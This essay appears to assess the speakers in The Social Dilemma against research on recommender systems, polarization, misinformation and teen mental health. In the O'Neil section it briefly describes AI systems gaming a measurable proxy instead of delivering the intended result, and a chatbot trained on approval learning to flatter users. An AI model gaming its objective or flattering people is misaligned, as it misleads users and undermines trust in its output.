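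Zuboff sees generative AI as a continuation of the same business. In an undated commentary for the Harvard centre, she repeats Privacy International's charge that companies built it by scraping and processing people's data. She also objects to Google's and OpenAI's moves into personalised advertising. Her priorities differ from those of Tristan Harris, who called in The Great Simplification (2026) for "red lines" to stop humanity losing control of AI. Zuboff's objections would apply even to an AI system that stayed entirely under its owner's control.

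### Lanier's paid-for Wikipedia

Jaron Lanier calls the slight change in what users do and think "the only possible product". He reasons that advertisers must be paying for what attention leads to, since they don't want attention for its own sake. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he describes the business as an empire for rent, in which customers pay to modify users' behaviour.

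This implies a different harm than the slogan does. Users lose some time if a company sells only their attention, and they can decide whether the service was worth it, but they may no longer be able to judge that well if the company sells changes in the users themselves.

"Only" is too strong, however. A plumber who advertises to people searching for a plumber may change whom they call, but he hasn't changed what they want. Many advertisers also pay for a chance to persuade people, whether or not it works. Lanier imagines a company offering to change the world by one percent for $10 million. Facebook's election message went to almost every adult American user who visited that day, and its estimated effect was about a seventh of one percent of the voting-age population. Lanier could fairly reply that this was one message on one day and that he is talking about years of messages, which neither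 experiment tested.

Lanier asks viewers to imagine that Wikipedia gave each reader a different definition, calculated to change that reader a little on behalf of whoever was paying. He says this is exactly what happens on Facebook and YouTube. The comparison is inexact, because Facebook doesn't normally rewrite a friend's post to suit an advertiser, but chooses which posts to show. It works better as an illustration of why feeds are hard to check. Two people who disagree about a Wikipedia article can open the same page, but neither can easily see what the other's feed left out.

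Lanier argues that users should pay for social media so that the service works for them. When two people connect online now, he says, the money comes from "a sneaky third person" who wants to manipulate them. The Social Dilemma's FAQ cites Netflix, which earns the same from a subscriber who watches for ten hours a day as from one who watches for an hour a week. A subscription helps by removing one customer with an interest in changing the user, but it doesn't prevent the company from collecting data or make the service harmless.

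Lanier also wants people to delete their accounts, though he expects to persuade only a few. He hopes those few can discuss the problem from outside the "manipulation engines". The FAQ quotes him as saying that people privileged enough to do without social media have a responsibility to leave, but it adds that their leaving won't fix the system. He also says that another 20 years of the status quo would probably destroy civilisation. This forecast is much harder to support than his advice, because it relies on slight changes whose combined effect nobody has measured.

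Lanier disagrees with Harris about what generative AI is. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, he argues that people should see it as a tool that combines the work of many humans, and that thinking of it as a creature makes it harder to manage. He proposes "data dignity", under which people whose work shaped a result would get credit and sometimes payment. The idea builds on his complaint in the film that Silicon Valley treats users as neurons in a giant brain, who will never be paid or acknowledged. Harris worries more about losing control of AI than about crediting the people whose work it uses.

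### O'Neil on who defines success

Cathy O'Neil says that algorithms are "opinions embedded in code", because somebody has to decide what counts as success. In a 2017 TED talk, she uses the example of cooking for her family. She considers a meal successful if her children eat vegetables, while her youngest son would consider it successful if he got plenty of Nutella. These two definitions of success could lead to very different menus, even if both were applied to the same records of past dinners.

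The same thing happens in a feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender system has to order two videos. Viewers watch an angry argument for 6 minutes on average, and 30 percent later say it was worth their time. They watch a guide to mending a bicycle for 4 minutes on average, and 80 percent later say it was worth their time. With the same videos and viewers, the system ranks the argument first if its objective is minutes watched and the guide first if its objective is later approval.

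A company could also combine the two measures by adding the average minutes to the approval rate multiplied by some weight *w*. The argument then scores 6 + 0.3*w* and the guide 4 + 0.8*w*, so they tie when *w* is 4. The argument ranks higher if the company values a viewer's approval at less than four minutes of watching, and the guide does if it values approval at more. Data can't settle what *w* should be, and this is the opinion O'Neil is talking about.

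If another video promotes a useless cure, viewers might watch it for 3 minutes and 85 percent might approve of it because it comforts them. It would rank last by watch time but first by approval. Ranking by approval, the better objective, would therefore promote a falsehood, because approval doesn't measure truth any more than watch time does.

AI researchers face the same difficulty whenever they train a system to increase something measurable instead of what they want. A more capable system may make this worse, because it is better at finding ways to raise the number without delivering the result. Replacing clicks with approval doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that learns to please people may learn to flatter them.

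O'Neil concludes that "AI cannot solve the problem of fake news", because Google has no better proxy for truth than a click. The film cuts to her right after a clip of Mark Zuckerberg promising more AI tools, which makes her appear to refute him. But he was talking about finding accounts that behave in ways no real person would, and software can do that without determining whether a post is true.

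O'Neil's conclusion was too sweeping in 2020 and is even weaker now. Companies could already use fact-checkers' verdicts then, and AI systems can now look up a claim and compare it with published evidence. Her argument about success holds up better, because somebody still has to choose which sources the system trusts and what happens to a post that fails the check. A company that profits from the post has a reason to be lenient.

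O'Neil asked "whose opinion?" of algorithms in general at the Harvard panel, and called for monitoring as routine as cockpit instruments. Yoder also reports that she warned that an algorithm can treat every group fairly and still be terrible for everyone. Harris looks for one cause behind many harms, while O'Neil wants auditors to measure each system's harms and find out who suffers them. Audits would suit a hiring program or a feed better than the AI race that worries Harris, because auditors need harm to measure.

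### McNamee and the 2.7 billion Truman Shows

Roger McNamee was an early investor in Facebook and knew its leaders personally. In his book *Zucked* (2019), he recalls writing to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command, shortly before the 2016 election to warn them about how people were misusing the service. In the film, though, he mostly offers a theory about how feeds affect shared knowledge.

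McNamee calls Facebook "2.7 billion Truman Shows", after the film about a man who doesn't know that his whole town is a television set. He says each user has a separate reality with its own facts and comes to believe that everyone agrees with them, which makes them easy to manipulate. He compares Facebook to a magician who invites you to pick any card after arranging which one you will pick. In the same way, he says, users choose their friends and links, but Facebook decides what reaches the feed.

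Rashida Richardson says much the same, that people are "operating on a different set of facts" and lose the ability to deal with information that contradicts them. She is best known for research on police forces that feed records of unlawful policing into software meant to predict crime, but the film doesn't use that research. On screen, she doesn't propose a remedy or discuss AI.

Justin Rosenstein gives the example of Google, which he says completes "Climate change is" with "a hoax" in some cities and with a phrase about destroying nature in others, depending on where you are and what Google knows about your interests. This is partly plausible, since Google has said that its suggestions reflect common searches and can vary with location and past searches. But the film doesn't show a test or name a city. Rosenstein also presents this as an example of different "results", but he is describing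 suggested searches, and someone who selects "Climate change is a hoax" may well get articles explaining that it isn't.

Facebook's users do see separate feeds, but McNamee's claim that they live in separate realities goes much further. Truman is the only real resident of his town, while Facebook's users talk to each other, watch the same elections and often see the same stories. Facebook can also show everyone the same thing, as it did with the voting box. Cable television, which Rosenstein also blames for polarization, shows every viewer of a channel the same programme, so people can evidently end up with different facts without personalised feeds. It would take experiments to show whether such feeds make the division worse, and McNamee doesn't cite any.

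McNamee's argument about Russia is better supported. "The Russians didn't hack Facebook", he says. They used tools that the company had built for legitimate advertisers. In 2017 Facebook found about 3,000 advertisements, costing roughly $100,000, from fake accounts probably run from Russia. The accounts broke Facebook's rules, but the advertising system worked as designed, so better security can't fix the problem. This doesn't show that the advertisements changed many votes, and McNamee's remark that Facebook may be the greatest tool of persuasion ever created goes far beyond what the two experiments found.

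McNamee wants laws that put users' interests ahead of the profits of "somebody who's already a billionaire". He thinks the present arrangement exists to protect the companies' privileges, whereas Harris describes people trapped by a business model. McNamee argued similarly about generative AI in a 2023 essay for *Time*, asking why corporations should be free to run an uncontrolled experiment on the whole population. Harris wants rival companies and countries to agree to slow down together, but a single government could act on McNamee's question without waiting for the others.

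## The evidence offered by Chaslot, DiResta, Haidt and Lembke

McNamee cites no experiments for his claim that personalised feeds divide people, but researchers have tested many of the remaining speakers' claims. They have studied YouTube the most.

### Chaslot's rabbit holes

Guillaume Chaslot began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010, according to KQED. In the film, he says the recommender system isn't designed to give people what they really want. He says it finds a few powerful rabbit holes, picks the one closest to a viewer's interests, and recommends it "over and over again" once they start watching. His example is the flat-Earth theory, which he says YouTube recommended hundreds of millions of times.

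Chaslot made the same claim on Twitter, in a post that TechnoLlama quotes. But YouTube doesn't show how often it recommends a video, as MIT Technology Review (2018) pointed out, so an outsider can only estimate the total. The number is also small relative to all the suggestions YouTube makes. YouTube had about two billion monthly users by 2020 and listed about 20 suggestions beside each video. If every user watched one video, YouTube would make 40 billion suggestions, and 400 million would be 1 percent of them.

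Chaslot set up AlgoTransparency to collect video recommendations. According to the project, its program used an account with no viewing history to search for a politician's name, followed the first recommendation six times in a row, and repeated this many times. For the French presidential election, the team followed the top three recommendations and ran the program daily for all 11 candidates, according to MediaShift (2017). Before the 2016 American election, Chaslot found that more than 80 percent of recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton", as The Markup recounts.

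This method captures what YouTube recommends to a viewer with no watch history who clicks the first suggestions. It can't show what regular viewers see, whether they click on it, or whether they would have found the same videos anyway. The 80 percent figure also depends on what people had uploaded. If most videos about the candidates favoured Trump, even a neutral system would mostly recommend those. Chaslot told The Next Web (2019) that the most recommended videos were usually innocuous.

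He later took part in a more rigorous study. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from the latest videos of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They trained software to recognise conspiracy videos and found that the share of recommendations leading to them peaked at almost 10 percent in late 2018. In January 2019 YouTube promised to recommend fewer, and the share fell to 3 percent by June before partly rising again. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, recommendations of conspiracy videos were only 40 percent less common at the end of the study than when YouTube made its promise.

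A study published in March 2020 found relatively few recommendations of flat-Earth videos. This doesn't refute Chaslot's number, because the study's data began only in October 2018 and didn't include personalised recommendations. But Orlowski's team was still revising the film when the study came out, and the finished version doesn't mention the decrease it reported.

### What later audits of YouTube found

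For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what 1,181 American adults watched and what YouTube recommended to them in the second half of 2020. They counted a rabbit hole whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to it or any channel like it. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits, among 3 percent of participants. 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels.

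The researchers call their result a lower bound because anyone YouTube had drawn in before 2019 might already have subscribed to such channels, and so wouldn't be counted. They also found support for the second half of Chaslot's description. When people watched a video from an "alternative" channel, a milder category than extremist, 48 percent of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative channels.

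Other researchers have used sock puppets, automated browsers that imitate users. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 of them on political videos and reported that YouTube recommended increasingly radical material, especially to right-leaning users. Their published article, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), was more cautious and described the increase in extremity as small. Channels they classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon, supplied at most 2.5 percent of recommendations, yet 36 percent of the sock puppets encountered at least one. These figures are compatible because someone with a 2.5 percent chance of seeing such a video in each recommendation has about a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one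 in 18 recommendations.

A sock puppet can't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. The study can't establish where those viewers' tastes came from, since earlier recommendations may have helped form them.

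Chaslot suggests installing browser extensions that remove YouTube's recommendations, but for the most partisan people in this study, doing so might have removed a moderating influence.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own choices. YouTube's algorithm favoured videos similar to the one a user was watching, which created what they call content rabbit holes. A system can therefore narrow the subjects someone watches without making their politics more extreme.

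Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, describes experiments that tested whether slanted video recommendations change people's minds. Just under 9,000 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site resembling YouTube, and more slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

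In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) followed people for a year and compared 52 Americans who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs with 286 whose attitudes had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 13 percent more language of grievance and 7 percent more anger. However, the group's exposure to both fell during the year, which doesn't look like a steady move toward more extreme videos. The study also can't separate the effect of the videos from the preferences of the people who chose them.

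The audits support Chaslot's claim that YouTube recommends more of what viewers already watch, but not his suggestion that it was still leading many ordinary viewers to extreme material when the film came out. YouTube's behaviour before 2019 is harder to judge because the company often changes its algorithms and outside researchers lack its data, as Brookings notes.

### Pizzagate groups and Myanmar

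Renée DiResta has better support from inside a company. She says in the film that Facebook suggested groups about Pizzagate, a false story about child trafficking at a pizza restaurant in Washington, to people "who had never searched for the term". The people she describes already belonged to anti-vaccine groups or had shown an interest in other conspiracy theories, so they weren't a random selection. Her evidence is her own observation of such groups, which can establish that Facebook made these suggestions but not how often people accepted them.

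According to a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2020, 64 percent of people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendation tools. Some of them might have found the groups anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many Facebook users joined one. Still, it suggests that recommendations mattered much more to the growth of these groups than to extremist viewing on YouTube in 2020.

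DiResta then says the story's spread "culminated" in a man taking a gun to the restaurant. This link is weaker, because the gunman, Edgar Maddison Welch, told the *New York Times* that he first heard the story by word of mouth and then looked it up online.

At the end of the film, DiResta advises people to check a source before sharing it. This might slow a rumour but wouldn't stop Facebook from recommending groups. In January 2021, Mark Zuckerberg said the company itself would permanently stop recommending political groups.

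DiResta, Josh Goldstein and colleagues later warned in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that language models could make propaganda cheaper to produce. In an experiment Goldstein published with other colleagues in 2024, about 44 percent of Americans who read propaganda written by GPT-3, an early language model, agreed with its claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read real foreign propaganda and 24 percent of those who read neither. This supports DiResta's point in the film that technology makes manipulation cheap, although people who agree with an article just after reading it may not have changed their minds lastingly.

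Cynthia Wong, formerly of Human Rights Watch, says that Facebook gave Myanmar's military a new way to "help incite violence" against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked them in 2017. Wong explains that phone shops installed Facebook and opened accounts for customers, many of whom knew no other part of the internet.

UN investigators reached a similar conclusion in 2018. They called Facebook a "useful instrument" for spreading hatred and its response slow and ineffective. They asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, so they hadn't settled how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. A report that Facebook commissioned that year agreed that the company hadn't done enough.

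Wong's claim doesn't depend on a recommender system, because soldiers posing as fans of pop stars could spread propaganda through pages that people had chosen to follow. Amnesty International went further in 2022 and argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. More moderators who read Burmese would help whether or not Amnesty is right, but changing what the feed optimizes for would help only if it is.

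### False news and political division

Tristan Harris says an MIT study found that fake news on Twitter spreads six times faster than true news. He is referring to *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which covered about 126,000 stories that roughly 3 million people shared between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The study included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so the ratio doesn't describe news in general.

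They found that people, not bots, caused the difference. Removing automated accounts from the data left the result almost unchanged. False stories tended to be more novel and surprising to the people who shared them. The study didn't test Twitter's recommender system. For most of the period Twitter showed posts in chronological order, so false stories could evidently spread faster than true ones without an algorithm that favoured them.

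Experiments on feeds have had mixed results on polarization. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the services, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party hardly changed. In a companion study, Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also without reducing polarization. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its algorithmic feed may have been less harmful than normal.

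More targeted changes to feeds have had an effect. Before the 2024 election, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder.

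An experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 may help explain the null results from 2020. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks moved towards conservative positions on several issues but did not become more hostile to the other party. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the researchers turned it off. Removing an algorithm after years of use may therefore not reveal the effects it has already had.

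These effects are real but modest. In its reply to the film, Facebook said that polarization existed long before social media, and the experiments provide no evidence that feeds are the main cause of polarization.

### Haidt and teenage girls

Jonathan Haidt says that depression and anxiety among American teenagers began to rise sharply between 2011 and 2013. The film gives these figures for girls:

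| Measure | Older teenage girls | Girls of about 10 to 14 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | up 62% | up 189% | 2009 |
| Suicide | up 70% | up 151% | 2001–2010 average |

The figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Haidt describes the self-harm figures as hospital admissions, but they match a 2017 study in *JAMA* by Mercado and colleagues, which counted emergency department visits. The rate for the younger girls rose from 110 visits per 100,000 in 2009 to 318 in 2015, a 189 percent increase. Suicide is much rarer at that age, so an increase of 151 percent amounts to roughly one more death a year for every 100,000 girls.

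Haidt infers the cause from the timing. Children born after about 1996 were the first to use social media in middle school, and he says the pattern "points to social media". The timing is suggestive, but it would also fit anything else that changed for teenagers in those years. For example, American doctors were screening more teenagers for depression, which could have increased the number of recorded cases, though it can't explain the rise in suicides. Suicide also rose among middle-aged Americans, who hadn't grown up with social media.

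*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that he had mistaken correlation for cause and that teenagers who are already struggling may turn to social media more. In December 2023 the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

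Haidt replies that studies like Orben and Przybylski's combine boys with girls and television with Instagram. When he and Jean Twenge looked only at girls and social media, they found a considerably stronger association. This answers the objection that the association is small, but it doesn't show that social media is the cause.

Experiments can test for causation, but most have studied adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, and the Instagram effect was concentrated among women under 25. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of these experiments lasted only days, so participants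 might still have been missing their apps, and that longer experiments had found more benefit.

Haidt's best reply is that such experiments test the wrong thing, because he thinks the harm came from a whole generation moving its social life online. A girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with friends who stay. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer to testing his claim by comparing American colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But these were college students in the mid-2000s using a much simpler Facebook, so the study supports Haidt's argument about social comparison more than the film's argument about algorithms.

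Another experiment suggests why individual choice may not be enough. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed on it, but would pay $28 on average for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave it.

This is also the best argument for an age limit. In the film, Haidt recommends no social media before high school and says he would prefer 16. Australia adopted that age on 10 December 2025. Its law requires services including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government said companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

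That number measures what the companies did, not whether teenagers stayed off social media or felt better. The law took effect across Australia on the same day, so researchers have no region without it to use as a comparison. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the two groups share friends, which would make the collective effect Haidt expects harder to detect.

Haidt has made a similar case about AI. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, he argued that AI would make social media more addictive and more useful to manipulators, and again proposed a minimum age of 16.

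### Lembke and the dopamine argument

Anna Lembke argues that because humans evolved to survive in groups, contact with other people releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward pathway. She says that social media "optimizes this connection" and so can be addictive. She also mentions a "pleasure-pain balance", which she explains in her book *Dopamine Nation* (2021). There she argues that the brain compensates for pleasure by tipping towards discomfort. With enough repetition it stays there, in a dopamine deficit, and the person needs the activity just to feel normal.

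Dopamine release alone doesn't show that something is addictive, because food, music and conversation release it too. Neuroscientists also associate dopamine more with wanting and learning than with pleasure. Lembke's argument therefore supports only the more cautious claim that social media has the potential for addiction, not her statement that it "is a drug". To support that statement, she needs evidence that some people lose control of their use and continue despite serious harm.

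As a clinician, she can report patients who fit that description. But psychiatrists haven't agreed to call social media addiction a disorder. The American manual of mental disorders, DSM-5, accepts gambling as an addiction and lists internet gaming as a condition for further study, but has no diagnosis for social media. The World Health Organization's classification includes gaming disorder but not social media addiction. Gambling is accepted as an addiction even though it involves no drug, so the omission of social media reflects doubt about the evidence more than any objection in principle.

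The film also shows that people can misjudge how much they use their phones. Lembke's son James guesses that he spends an hour to an hour and a half a day on his, but the phone recorded 2 hours and 50 minutes. Such errors are a problem for surveys that ask teenagers about their screen time, including many of those in the dispute over Haidt's claims. But underestimating phone use doesn't show that a person is unable to stop.

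Lembke usually recommends giving up the activity for about a month. Allcott and colleagues found a small average improvement when people left Facebook or Instagram for longer than that, which suggests that most users aren't in a severe deficit, though a few could still have benefited greatly. Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the definition. Cheng and colleagues (2021) combined surveys from 32 countries and got about 5 percent with the strictest criteria and 25 percent with the loosest.
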